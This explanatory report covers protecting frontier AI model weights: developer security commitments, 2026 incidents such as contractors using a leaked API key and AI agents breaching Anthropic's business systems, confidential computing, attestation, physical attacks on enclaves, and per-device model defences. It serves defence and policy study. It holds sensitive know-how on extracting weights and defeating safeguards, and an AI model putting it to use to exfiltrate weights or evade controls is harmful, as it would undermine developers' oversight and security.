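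Anthropic intends these protections to stop criminal groups, terrorists, politically motivated hackers, corporate spies and the untargeted attacks that states make on many organisations at once. They do not cover a state that specifically targets Anthropic, or about ten other groups with comparable resources. They also exclude what the company calls sophisticated insiders, people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Such people are among the best placed to steal a model. Reducing the risk from insiders is a main goal of SL3, so ASL-3 is the weaker standard despite the similar name.

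In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in February, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections regardless of what other developers do. It recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 once models could help well-resourced groups develop new weapons of mass destruction, or could automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic says it cannot commit to that level alone. It argues that if a careful developer stopped to strengthen its defences while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace.

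This argument is more persuasive about pausing development than about guarding weights. Extra guards and isolated networks are expensive and can slow research, but a developer that pays for them lowers the chance that its own model is stolen, whatever its competitors do. The argument has some force when a competitor's model is equally dangerous and poorly protected, since a thief could steal that one instead.

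Anthropic distributes its models widely. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, as available directly from the company and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. A version for national security work runs in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user has a security clearance. An extra site like this can be better guarded than the others. If RAND was right about standard services, reaching SL4 on the commercial clouds would require special arrangements with each provider.

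A second Risk Report followed on 14 August 2026, covering events up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. According to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic again put sophisticated insiders and states with new methods of attack outside the scope of its weight security, and said that no leading developer, itself included, could yet stop them. Anthropic listed ten main controls but withheld caveats about six, without saying which six.

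Anthropic also gave three reasons to expect the problem to get worse. Its models are spreading to new computing capacity at providers whose security varies. Attackers are improving faster than defences. And as the company makes distillation and other misuse of its service more difficult, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. In the first reason, Anthropic itself acknowledges that wider deployment increases its exposure. The third suggests that better protection of the service could lead to more attacks on the least secure site.

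### Whether cloud staff count as insiders

Anthropic's use of other companies' clouds led to a public dispute about what ASL-3 covers. A critic pointed out that the policy promises protection from corporate spies, while some of the cloud companies that run Claude also compete with Anthropic. Their employees have physical or remote access to machines that process Claude's weights. If those employees count as outsiders, Anthropic has promised to stop them from stealing the weights, which would be very difficult. If they count as sophisticated insiders, the promise doesn't cover theft by hundreds of people who don't work for Anthropic and may have interests opposed to it. The critic thought few readers of the policy would expect that exclusion.

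Anthropic's side replied that thousands of people at its partners do not have authorised access to the weights, and that the critic was reading the policy in an unusual way. On this view, a technician who can touch a server has no permission to open the files on it, and doing so would be the kind of breach the controls are meant to prevent. The critic agreed that it makes sense to distinguish permission to use the weights from permission to copy them to a new machine or to work on them without detailed logs, but answered that almost nobody at a partner would have formal authorisation anyway, and that the policy's definition depends on access to the systems.

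The wording supports the critic, because Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider by access to "systems that process model weights" and did not mention who employs the person. The best evidence for the other side is in the same document, which requires partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders, separation between customers, audit logs and approval for access. Those requirements probably reduce the risk considerably, but they don't settle whether Anthropic has promised to withstand a determined employee of a cloud company. Anthropic could clarify this in a sentence. Until it does, each cloud provider it adds increases the number of people whose status is unclear.

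### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs specified security controls before release, including strict limits on access, several layers of defence and independent audits. If a model reaches Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has worked out safeguards and security standards suited to that level. OpenAI's commitments are harder to compare with other developers' because the framework does not use RAND's levels.

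In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out hacking abilities at the higher threshold, Critical. The AI Security Institute later concluded that its Zero Energy test supported a Critical rating. OpenAI added protection for Astra's weights, which was sensible because the model could help a thief break into other companies. It is unclear whether the added protection was enough, since the attackers most interested in such a model include states.

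Google DeepMind ties its promises more closely to RAND's scale. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends a security level for each dangerous ability it tracks. It recommends roughly SL2 for most kinds of misuse, such as serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind presents the higher levels partly as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that one company's precautions do little if others leave similar models exposed.

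The two companies therefore agree that a model able to automate AI research calls for about SL4, but they differ over weapons. Anthropic recommends SL4 for models that could help well-resourced groups create new biological or chemical weapons, while Google DeepMind generally recommends SL2 for biological misuse. They differ partly because Google DeepMind's threshold is about helping people with few resources. Even so, two customers could hold models with similar abilities under quite different rules.

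### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews that found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, who once worked on the National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither had fully reached SL3. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser and one of the experts RAND consulted for its 2024 study, said the companies' spending on security did not match their warnings about risk. She thought they could do much more and that the government should require it.

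Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said that RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems. The objection about access is reasonable because an outside reviewer can't test whether the company's limits on outgoing data work or see the caveats it withheld from its August report. But internal access could also have revealed weaknesses, so the lack of it doesn't show that the rating was too low.

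The most important point, that Anthropic falls short of SL4, is little disputed. The company itself says that it cannot reliably stop states that use new methods of attack, and SL4 is meant to stop states' ordinary operations. Whether Anthropic fully meets SL3 is less clear and depends largely on its protection against insiders. Its published promises exclude people with access to the systems that process the weights, so an outsider reading them would probably reach roughly the same rating, "just below SL3". OpenAI's rating rests more on the newspaper's sources. It came after the release of GPT-6 Astra, so in the reviewers' judgement the extra protection for that model had not moved the company above level 3.

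A single rating for a company can also hide large differences between its sites. If a developer at SL3 gives a copy of a model to a customer at SL1, the model has about SL1 protection against attackers who know the customer has it. To keep the model at SL3, the developer has to bring everyone who holds the weights up to that level.

### Access without the weights

Two incidents in 2026 show how much access an intruder can gain without obtaining a developer's weights. In April, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key. ai.rud.is reports that the key let them use several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release because of its hacking ability. They had access to it for about two weeks. Anthropic ended their access within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed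 the flaw the same day. It said the contractors had not reached any weights or customer data.

For those two weeks, the contractors could query a restricted model and, like a thief who had stolen the weights, might have used it to find flaws in other companies' software. But unlike a thief, they depended on Anthropic's computers for every answer, and they lost access when the key stopped working.

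Access to models can spread much more widely than their weights do, and it often gets less attention. In August Anthropic also disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 its filters against biological weapons had not worked on traffic from the outside firms that supply human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people, vetted only by those firms, had exchanged some 133 million messages with the models during that period. The setting that turned off the filters had also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. No weights left the company in this case either. Security levels for weights would not have prevented the failure, because these people used the models through an approved route.

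The security startup Cathedral reported the second intrusion in October, saying that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (October 2026), the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations with its models. It accused Cathedral of overstating the danger and breaking the rules of its programme for reporting security flaws. Cathedral said it had followed the standards for such research.

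Anthropic separates its networks so that a break-in at an office system does not give direct access to the weights. The outcome is consistent with that separation working, but it is weak evidence, because Cathedral had reason to stop and announce its success, while a spy agency would have reason to stay and keep looking. Salary records and private messages would also help such an agency decide which employees to approach. Both incidents started with an outside supplier. A developer that adds suppliers, clouds and customers should expect more intrusions of this kind, even if it makes no more copies of its weights.

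### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can show compliance. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders and non-state outside groups. The code does not assign a RAND level, but it calls for several measures from RAND's benchmarks, including encryption, limits on access to the weights, limits on output and, where appropriate, confidential computing.

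The code comes close to requiring a count of copies. For weights that a developer has not made public, it calls for a secure internal register of every device and location that stores them. On a plain reading, this includes machines at a cloud company or a customer. A developer that keeps the register properly would know how many sites hold its weights and could discover forgotten copies. But the code does not limit the number of locations, so a developer may add a hundred if it records and protects them. Developers also do not have to publish the number, so outsiders still cannot compare their exposure.

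California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires less detail. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. It must follow that framework, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for a violation. The law lets the developer choose the level of protection and does not require it to count copies, sites or people with access. A developer could therefore move its weights from three data centres to three hundred offices and still comply, as long as its published framework allowed this.

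The two sets of rules also treat a discovered theft differently. Under the European code, a developer should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including the removal of its weights, within five days. SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a spy agency copied a model and used it quietly, a developer that discovered the theft would probably not have to report it under SB 53.

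## Keeping weights secret on computers that others own

A developer can encrypt a model's weights while sending them to a customer and while they are stored on the customer's disks. To run the model, however, a processor needs the weights in readable form, because calculating with encrypted weights is far too slow for a large model. Whoever administers a computer can normally read anything in its memory, so the developer needs a way for the customer's machine to use the weights without the customer ever seeing them.

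RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to protecting AI systems, recommends encrypting weights in storage and in transit, and keeping them on secure servers rather than local devices. Encryption prevents someone who steals a disk or intercepts a download from reading the weights, but it doesn't protect the copy in use. DVD encryption had the same weakness, because every player had to contain a key.

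### How the developer releases the key

Suppose a developer sells a model to a bank that wants to run it in its own building. The developer encrypts the weights, sends the file and keeps the decryption key. The bank's server has processors that support confidential computing, which means they can set aside an area of memory that neither the operating system nor the bank's administrators can read.

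Before sending the key, the developer checks what is running in that area. As the software loads, the processor computes a fingerprint of it, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single character of the code. The processor then signs the fingerprint with the chip's own secret key, and the signed result is called an attestation. The developer's checking service uses the manufacturer's records to confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip, and compares the fingerprint with those of approved software. If an administrator at the bank has added a line of code that copies the weights to a disk, the fingerprint won't match and the developer won't send the key.

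If everything matches, the service sends the key in a form that only the protected area can open. The server decrypts the weights there and starts answering requests. The copy on the bank's disks stays encrypted, and so does anything the main processor writes to its protected memory.

The developer can also make the permission expire. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, published in September 2026, describes the permission as a renewable lease that ends when fresh evidence from the machine no longer matches the approved state. The lease lets the developer enforce security updates by removing outdated versions from the approved list. A bank that hasn't updated will then lose access to its model at the next renewal.

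A lease does not protect weights that have already leaked, and its length is a compromise between reliability and security. With a one-day lease, a network failure would shut down the bank's model within a day. A 90-day lease would keep the model running through a long failure, but someone who tampered with the machine just after a check could have almost three months before the next check.

Sites with no outside connection are the hardest to manage in this way. Microsoft says they cannot rely on live detection, new policies or revocation from the cloud, so they have to check the hardware's evidence locally. The developer therefore depends on a checking service inside the customer's building. Microsoft advises these sites to postpone risky work when the hardware can't supply acceptable evidence.

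### Trusting the machine and trusting the files

Attestation identifies the machine and software that will handle the weights. It doesn't show whether the weights, or the other files the machine loads, are genuine, so an approved machine could still run a sabotaged model. Microsoft checks this separately, using provenance, a signed record of where a file came from and how its maker built it. It wants both kinds of evidence before anyone releases a key. Provenance alone isn't enough, because a thief can steal a genuine model from a compromised machine.

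The developer worries mostly about the machine, because a thief would look for the weights there. The bank may have more to lose from a tampered model file. If somebody replaced its model with a version trained to favour certain loan applicants, the server could still pass a check that covered only the machine and its software. A signature on the file shows who signed it, but an intruder may have controlled the computer that built the file. Microsoft therefore wants the build computer to produce its own attestation, whatever built that computer's software to do the same, and so on until the chain reaches hardware that the checker accepts.

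Neither kind of evidence reveals a mistake in approved software. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda for the field by researchers at the security company Irregular, RAND and several other organisations, warns that even the most advanced systems of this type depend on dozens of components, and that a compromise of any one can expose the weights. Wide deployment puts the same mistake on many customers' machines, and a strict list of approved software makes this worse by making those machines more alike. The lease at least lets the developer force a repair everywhere within one renewal period.

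Gekker and colleagues also say that the industry lacks a common standard for attestation, which makes it expensive to check many kinds of hardware. In September 2026, the security company OPAQUE proposed an open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, to tie weights to approved machines. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of attestations from real chips. Such a demonstration can show that the formats are compatible, but not that a real server would prevent the weights from leaving.

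### The leading models now on offer

Until recently, customers of leading closed models usually had to send their data to someone else's cloud. In April 2025, Google Cloud announced that it would bring Gemini to customers' own data centres, on Nvidia machines available from Google or another supplier. Customers can choose a version connected to Google's cloud or an air-gapped one, which has no link to outside networks. The US government had already authorised the air-gapped product for Secret and Top Secret work, according to thenote.app's *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*. In April 2026, Google Cloud released a preview of its latest Gemini Flash models for the connected version. Cirrascale, a smaller cloud company, also sells both versions, which puts another organisation between Google and the customer.

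Claude first became available in customers' buildings on 2 December 2026, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026). It was already running in Amazon's clouds for classified work, but at Amazon's own sites. Under the new arrangement, the customer provides the space and power, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) installs and runs the equipment, which it calls an AI Factory. A customer can use the installation alone or share it with a group it trusts, such as several agencies of one government. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reported the next day that OpenAI's models are becoming available in the same way. AWS expects an installation to take three to six months once the building is ready.

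Wheatley (2026) reports in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* that customers can choose Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, with the more capable Claude Fable available in a limited number of regions. Whatever its reason, this limit keeps Anthropic's strongest public models out of some of the new sites. Amazon named three interested organisations: the Turkish bank Akbank, the Brazilian oil company Petrobras and the Brazilian legal technology firm Forlex.

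Sellers respond to security concerns mainly by pointing to confidential computing. Amazon says its latest Nitro hardware, Nitro v7, gives "Zero Operator Access" to the AI chips, so that even the AWS staff who run the machines cannot see what is on them, and that AWS meets Anthropic's security requirements. According to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально*, Amazon named Nitro v7 as one reason Anthropic allowed Claude on customers' premises at all. NVIDIA likewise credits the speed and confidential computing of its Blackwell chips with making on-premises Gemini possible, and The Paypers' *NVIDIA teams up with Google Cloud to bring AI reasoning to businesses* repeats the claim that model owners can protect their models from unauthorised access and tampering.

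Most of these promises concern the customer's data. AWS and Anthropic assure the bank that they can't read its prompts, its files or the model's answers. They have given far less detail about how they keep the bank from reading the weights. In *Claude on-premises*, a critical review for the German site KIberblick, Cornelißen (2026) found no statement about who owns the weights in an AI Factory and no independent test of Zero Operator Access. Without a published test, outsiders have to rely on the sellers' claims, though the protection isn't necessarily weak and Anthropic may well have examined it privately.

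The AWS arrangement makes it harder for a customer's administrator to steal the weights. In an AI Factory, AWS operates the machines and manages them through a link to one of its cloud regions, so the administrator has no routine way to install software on them. Cornelißen counts AWS's control as a drawback for customers, who remain dependent on two American companies, but it helps protect the weights. By contrast, nobody can attack an air-gapped site over the internet, but the supplier cannot monitor it from outside or withdraw permission remotely.

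### When the thief can open the machine

Confidential computing mainly defends against software attacks and privileged operators, such as an administrator at a cloud company or an intruder who has taken over the operating system. Many vendors do not claim to protect against an attacker who can open the server and work on its hardware.

Researchers have since shown that the exclusion matters in practice. In the autumn of 2025, university teams published three attacks (Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail) that together defeated protections on server processors from Intel and AMD. All three required physical access, but none needed the resources of a state. The TEE.fail team also obtained keys that genuine machines use to sign attestations, and showed that it could use them to undermine the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips.

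Intel and AMD replied that they do not promise protection against physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it did not plan to issue fixes. Nvidia said that physical security measures reduce the risk. Developers remain exposed, because if a thief can forge an attestation, a developer's own checking service may send the decryption key to a machine that has no protection at all. The manufacturer can stop accepting a chip's signatures only after it learns of the theft, which a careful thief would hide.

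Nvidia's confidential computing for AI chips controls which programs may read a graphics processor's memory and encrypts data on its way there, but the weights sit in that memory unencrypted, according to *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026). The processor reads the weights so often that decrypting them each time would slow it down too much. Someone with direct access to the hardware might therefore still recover them.

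Jain and colleagues add that confidential computing protects only a limited area. The largest group of Nvidia processors it can cover fills one rack, and traffic between racks is unprotected. When a model runs across several machines, a single machine without the feature breaks the protection. They say that confidential computing adds a delay of roughly 10% to 20%, and that most models run without it as a result.

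Excluding physical attacks from the threat model is fairly reasonable in a cloud company's data centre. An outsider would have to get past the company's guards and locked racks to touch a server, and the company itself has a large business to lose if customers stop trusting it. RAND's SL4 calls for strict physical security as well as confidential computing, and Microsoft likewise says that physical controls must deal with what attestation cannot detect.

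When a server sits in a bank's building, the bank employs the guards, controls the doors and cameras, and has the machine for years. This hardly matters for the bank's own data, because the bank has no reason to break into a server to read its own prompts. But the developer wants to keep the weights secret from the bank itself, so the bank's physical control matters a great deal. Zero Operator Access can therefore be a strong promise to the customer and a much weaker one to the developer, even though both promises rely on the same hardware.

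Akbank and Petrobras are unlikely to steal Claude. A large company that took apart a supplier's server would risk a lawsuit and losing access to future models, and AWS might notice when a machine went offline. Attacks on hardware also take skill, and a mistake could ruin a very expensive machine. The more likely threats are a single employee with access to the server room, or a government that orders the company to let it in.

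Confidential computing still lowers the risk at such a site, because it narrows the possible thieves from anyone with administrator access to people who can work on the hardware unobserved. How much it lowers the risk depends on who controls the room where the hardware sits. A developer could insist on its own locks, cameras and visiting inspectors, but each would make an on-premises sale more expensive and less attractive to a customer that wanted independence.

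### Scrambling the weights in memory

Jain and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built CloakLM, software to try to make stolen memory contents useless. Programs that run large models normally store the weights in a predictable order in long, unbroken stretches of memory. A thief who gets the raw contents can use that order to work out which numbers belong to which part of the model.

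CloakLM loads the parts of a model's weights in a random order, scatters them across memory and can move them later. The program that runs the model uses a map to find them. CloakLM also fills the spare capacity of the connection between the graphics processor and the rest of the server with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data through it.

The researchers tested CloakLM on models of 8 to 30 billion weights. Without it, they could reconstruct up to 11 gigabytes of a model from memory contents in about eight hours, but with it they could not reconstruct even 64 megabytes in that time. The meaningless traffic raised the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

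CloakLM added little delay. Answers came as quickly as before, provided it rearranged the memory no more than about once every thousand steps of calculation. Each rearrangement took one and a half to three seconds. CloakLM also added about nine seconds to the loading time of the smallest model and 36 seconds to that of the largest.

These are good results against attacks that rely on an orderly memory. The researchers did not test an attacker who had studied CloakLM and adapted to it, and they expect that a determined one may find a way around it. They tested one of the two attacks only in simulation, on a small classifier, because the real version needs special hardware. They say they aim to make theft harder, not to guarantee secrecy. The slower copying is the least useful part against a customer, because someone who has the machine for a year can easily wait eight minutes.

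CloakLM also depends on the server's operating system and the software that runs the model being trustworthy, because anyone who controls them can read the map. It therefore suits a developer that rents machines from a cloud company and controls the software on them, but is poorly suited to an ordinary on-premises server, where the customer's administrator controls the operating system. On such a server, CloakLM would need confidential computing to keep the administrator out. CloakLM could then add an obstacle for someone who accessed the graphics processor's memory directly, which confidential computing does not prevent.

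### A sealed module for the weights

Gekker and colleagues describe a more ambitious proposal, the secure weight module. It would be a tamper-resistant device that stores a model's weights and does all the calculation inside the same enclosure. The device would receive requests and return answers, but its hardware would have no instruction for sending out the weights. RAND's SL5 relies on sealed devices of this kind.

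Banks already use a simpler device, the hardware security module, which holds secret keys and uses them without revealing them. Keys are tiny and the calculations with them are short, but a secure weight module would need the power of a full graphics processor inside its enclosure. Gekker and colleagues suggest a chip that can only run a finished model. The owner could write the weights to its storage only once, and requests and answers would be kept in a separate area. A second circuit would watch for invalid operations. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would detect it and erase its secrets.

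The module's main advantage over confidential computing is that far less could go wrong. An ordinary server has an operating system, drivers and layers of other software, and a flaw in any of them may expose the weights. The module would have almost none of this software. Engineers might be able to prove mathematically that its most important protections work, which is probably impractical for a general-purpose processor with billions of transistors.

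Nobody has built the complete module, and Gekker and colleagues expect it to be several years from production. They want it to slow a model by less than 10%. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against the most capable states will take 18 months to four years to develop. The owner would also need a safe way to repair the module's own software, since an update that changes how the module works also changes its attestation.

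A specialised chip also carries a commercial risk. The proposal is designed around the transformer, the design behind most current language models, but developers keep changing their designs. If a module takes four years to develop, it may by then run the models that need protecting slowly or not at all. A more flexible chip would stay useful for longer but would bring back some of the complexity that the module is supposed to remove.

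Even a perfect module would not prevent distillation, because it would still give out answers. Gekker and colleagues call this an open problem and suggest that the module could return less detail in each answer, add a little noise or monitor requests for suspicious patterns. On a customer's premises, the module might be the only part of the system able to count those requests for the developer.

The same agenda ranks both technologies among the ten most important priorities in AI security. More than 20 experts contributed to it, and 14 of them scored the proposals at a workshop. They ranked a national strategy for deterring the theft and sabotage of AI first, confidential computing fourth, and the secure weight module eighth. With so few people scoring, the gap between fourth and eighth may not mean much.

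Neither technology made the separate top ten for cost-effectiveness, which also considered how difficult each proposal was and how much work others were already doing on it. The module probably missed the list because of its difficulty. Confidential computing is further along, and Microsoft is working on it with OpenAI, as is Amazon with Anthropic, but Gekker and colleagues still see a substantial gap between demonstrations and systems in daily use.

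## The same model on many devices

When a company sells phones or cars that all contain the same model, every buyer can try to extract the weights, whereas a model on a bank's server gives only one customer that chance. If one buyer succeeds, the weights in all the other devices are no longer secret, however well their owners protect them.

Each extra guarded site adds another chance of a break-in and theft. The risk grows differently for phones, because anyone can buy one and work on it undisturbed for a year. Selling a million phones instead of a thousand hardly changes the chance that somebody extracts the model, but a successful extraction exposes a thousand times as many phones. Devices that are not on sale, such as military drones, are harder to get because an enemy has to capture one first.

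### DVDs and Blu-ray discs

Film studios faced this problem in the 1990s. They wanted every DVD player to show their films and no computer to copy them, so each player had to contain a secret key. The computer scientist Touretzky (2001) explained the scheme to a Californian court in *Declaration of David S. Touretzky in Support of Motion for Summary Judgement*, as part of a case about DVD-copying software. Each disc held an encrypted film and 409 copies of the disc's own key, which a player needed to decrypt the film. Each copy was encrypted with a different player key, and different products had different player keys. If a player key leaked, the studios could stop using it on future discs, and the other products would keep working.

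In 1999 one manufacturer neglected to encrypt the key in its DVD player. Patrizio (1999) reported in *Why the DVD Hack Was a Cinch* that this mistake helped two European hackers write DeCSS, a program that copies films from DVDs. A student project at Stanford University identifies the manufacturer as Xing Technologies, a subsidiary of RealNetworks. The security specialist Schneier (1999) pointed out in *DVD Encryption Broken* that a single player's key could open every DVD. Other manufacturers' care with their keys therefore made no difference.

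The studios dropped the Xing key from new discs, as the designers had planned. The leaked key still opened discs already on sale, but players that relied on it could not show new films. Weaknesses in the cipher itself then made the encryption permanently useless. Touretzky recounts that another programmer, Frank Stevenson, showed how these flaws exposed all the other player keys, and that a computer could soon find a film's key in less than a minute without any player key.

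Schneier thought a better cipher would not have saved the scheme. A player has to decrypt a film to show it, so the film and the key must both be readable at some point inside a machine the viewer owns. He accepted that secure hardware would solve this in principle, but called tamperproof hardware largely a myth.

The industry's next system, AACS, protected HD DVD and Blu-ray discs. It had a much stronger cipher and could revoke leaked keys so that they wouldn't work on new discs. The first player key appeared on the internet in February 2007, and discs that revoked it were due in shops on 22 May. *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), a post by Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, attributes part of the delay to a contract that gave manufacturers 90 days' notice before they lost a key. On 17 May, before the new discs' official release, the Antiguan company SlySoft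 released software that could copy them. SlySoft had apparently extracted a key from a different player and kept it secret until the industry had revoked the others.

Revoking a key protected only future discs. It could not undo copies already made, and the key still opened older discs. Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007) pointed out that attackers who fear losing a key may keep it secret and release only a few films. Once the industry revokes that key, they have no reason for restraint and can publish it, which lets anyone open every older disc. The industry might therefore do better to leave a key working even when it knows someone has extracted it.

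A company that revokes a captured device is in a similar position. The device gets no more updates, but whoever extracted its weights still has them. Giving each device its own decryption key makes revocation possible, as it did for disc players, but every key decrypts the same weights. The company does have an advantage over the studios in that a stolen model, unlike a copied film, goes out of date. It may also face fewer attackers, since far more people want free films than want the model that steers a delivery robot.

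### Four kinds of attacker

A company can also plan for someone opening one of its devices. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, November 2026), a paper from the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, proposes three questions for judging a fleet's defences: what an attacker can get from a single device, what that makes possible against the other devices, and how the owner can detect unauthorised changes and recover from them.

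For the company with two thousand delivery robots, the answer to the first question might include the weights, the robot's software and its login credentials. An attacker could study the weights to find sights that confuse every robot, or the software to find a flaw they all share. The third question is the hardest for robots that are often out of contact, because the company can't check them or send them new instructions.

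The answers depend on who the attacker is, and Oesch and colleagues describe four profiles:

- A1, query access: the attacker can choose what the device sees or hears and observe how it responds.
- A2, software control: the attacker controls an app, the operating system or a driver, but not the protected part of the processor.
- A3, device capture: the attacker holds the device and can read its storage, use its debugging connections, measure its power use or emissions, and try to cause limited faults.
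- A4, laboratory access: the attacker can also open the chips and probe their circuits.

A higher number doesn't always mean more power. Someone with only software control can cause certain faults, while someone who holds a device may still be unable to control its protected area. The researchers also want security claims to state the attacker's budget in queries, measurements, time, equipment and captured devices. A company might then claim that its robots can withstand a month of attacks by one skilled person with one robot. An independent tester could check that claim much more easily than a general claim that the robots are secure.

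### What each defence leaves open

Oesch and colleagues list eight defences in a table, with the attackers each one is meant for and the problems it leaves. The paper organises earlier research and reports no new experiments, so the table is a guide to what each defence can do at best.

| Defence | Attackers | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked start-up and updates | A2–A3 | Allows only approved software and models to run, and blocks a return to old versions | An approved model may itself be malicious |
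| Isolated area of the processor | A2, some A3 | Keeps code, data and keys away from other software | Attached components and physical attacks, depending on the chip |
| Protected settings for reprogrammable chips | A2–A3 | Keeps the hardware design secret and genuine | Weights stored outside the chip, and leaks while it runs |
| Disguised calculations | Some A3 | Makes measurements of power use and emissions less revealing | High cost, and attackers who adapt |
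| A different model on each device | After extraction | Limits how well an attack on one device works on others | Shared credentials and software flaws |
| Hardware-bound models | A1–A3, depending on the design | Stops a copied model from working properly on other hardware | Attackers who query the device or imitate its model |
| Attestation and monitoring | A2–A3 | Gives evidence that a device is in an approved state | Untested inputs and future behaviour |
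| Watermarks and fingerprints | After disclosure | Shows who owns a leaked model or which device it came from | Private use of a stolen copy |

None of the eight is listed against A4, the attacker with a laboratory. A company that claims to resist such an attacker has to justify its physical protection separately. If states are likely to attack a fleet, its owner should probably assume they can extract the model.

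Isolated areas on small devices usually have little memory, which makes them less useful than those on servers. Many designs therefore put only some of the model's layers inside and leave the rest exposed. This can fail when a company has built its private model from a public one, because an attacker can use the public model to help reconstruct what the hidden layers do. The company should hide the parts that the attacker doesn't already know, even if other parts are easier to protect.

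In one set of designs that Oesch and colleagues cite, disguising the calculations raised a combined measure of chip area and delay by a factor of about five. That would be a serious burden on a drone, which has to lift its own battery. Some reprogrammable chips can instead erase their keys when they detect tampering, but an attacker who deliberately triggers the erasure might shut down a satellite or a heart monitor when somebody needs it.

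A hardware-bound model works properly only with a secret key held in its device. This may stop someone who only copies the file, but not necessarily an attacker who recovers usable weights by other means or keeps the captured device and continues to query it. Researchers later recovered information about the key in one such scheme without reading it from the device.

A watermark that is the same in every copy identifies only the company. To trace a leak to a device, the company has to give each copy its own fingerprint. It can then work out which device to revoke, much as the AACS authority had to work out which player's key had leaked. A fingerprint must survive further training of the model and attacks that compare several copies. It must also not point to an innocent customer, because revoking that customer's device would leave the real source of the leak untouched.

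Monitoring can include test inputs with known answers. A compromised device may recognise the tests and answer them correctly, so passing them is weak evidence that the model hasn't been extracted or altered. The tests are most useful against a model that was already sabotaged when the company approved it, because the other checks would accept that model as genuine. Stopping a healthy drone or heart monitor by mistake can do as much harm as an attack, so the owner has to decide in advance what a device that fails a test may continue to do.

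### A test of making devices differ

In *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a way of giving each device a different model. In their threat model, a company trains one model and distributes it inside an app. An attacker takes the app apart and learns the model's weights, its architecture and any defences built into it. The attacker then prepares adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a model misread them, and tries them on other people's devices. The attacker does not take those devices or alter their software.

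Most existing defences failed under these conditions. Adversarial training, which trains a model on altered inputs so that it learns to resist them, stopped none of the attacks. A method that adds randomness inside the model stopped at most 5.19%, and only 0.78% when the attacker had ten attempts. In a preliminary test, existing defences had given some protection against attackers who lacked an identical copy of the model. An attacker who has one can try altered inputs in private until one works, and that input will probably work on the other devices too. Retraining the model separately for each device helped, but it is expensive.

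The researchers' alternative, VeilNN, turns one trained model into a different version for each user. It adds artificial neurons, the small units of calculation in a network, in groups whose effects cancel out. It also slightly changes the weights and splits, adds and merges layers. The versions are meant to do the same job about equally well but make different mistakes. At the recommended settings, their performance on the original task differed from the original model's by an average of 3.29%.

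The team tested VeilNN on image classifiers, including AlexNet and ResNet, using standard image datasets, such as handwritten digits and everyday objects. These networks are small by current standards, and none generates text or controls a vehicle. An attack counted as successful if it caused any wrong answer, which is easier than causing a particular one.

The paper defines defence success as the share of attacks prepared on one device that fail on the others. It reports an average of 49.19% and a best result of 81.19%, so on average slightly more than half of the attacks still worked. If the same rate applied to delivery robots, a road sign altered to confuse one robot would confuse about a thousand of the fleet's two thousand.

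The abstract refers to four types of attack, but the average covers five. Defence success against those five ranges from 43.74% to 57.71%, far below 81.19%, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain which attack, network or setting produced the higher figure. The average is therefore a better guide to how well VeilNN works.

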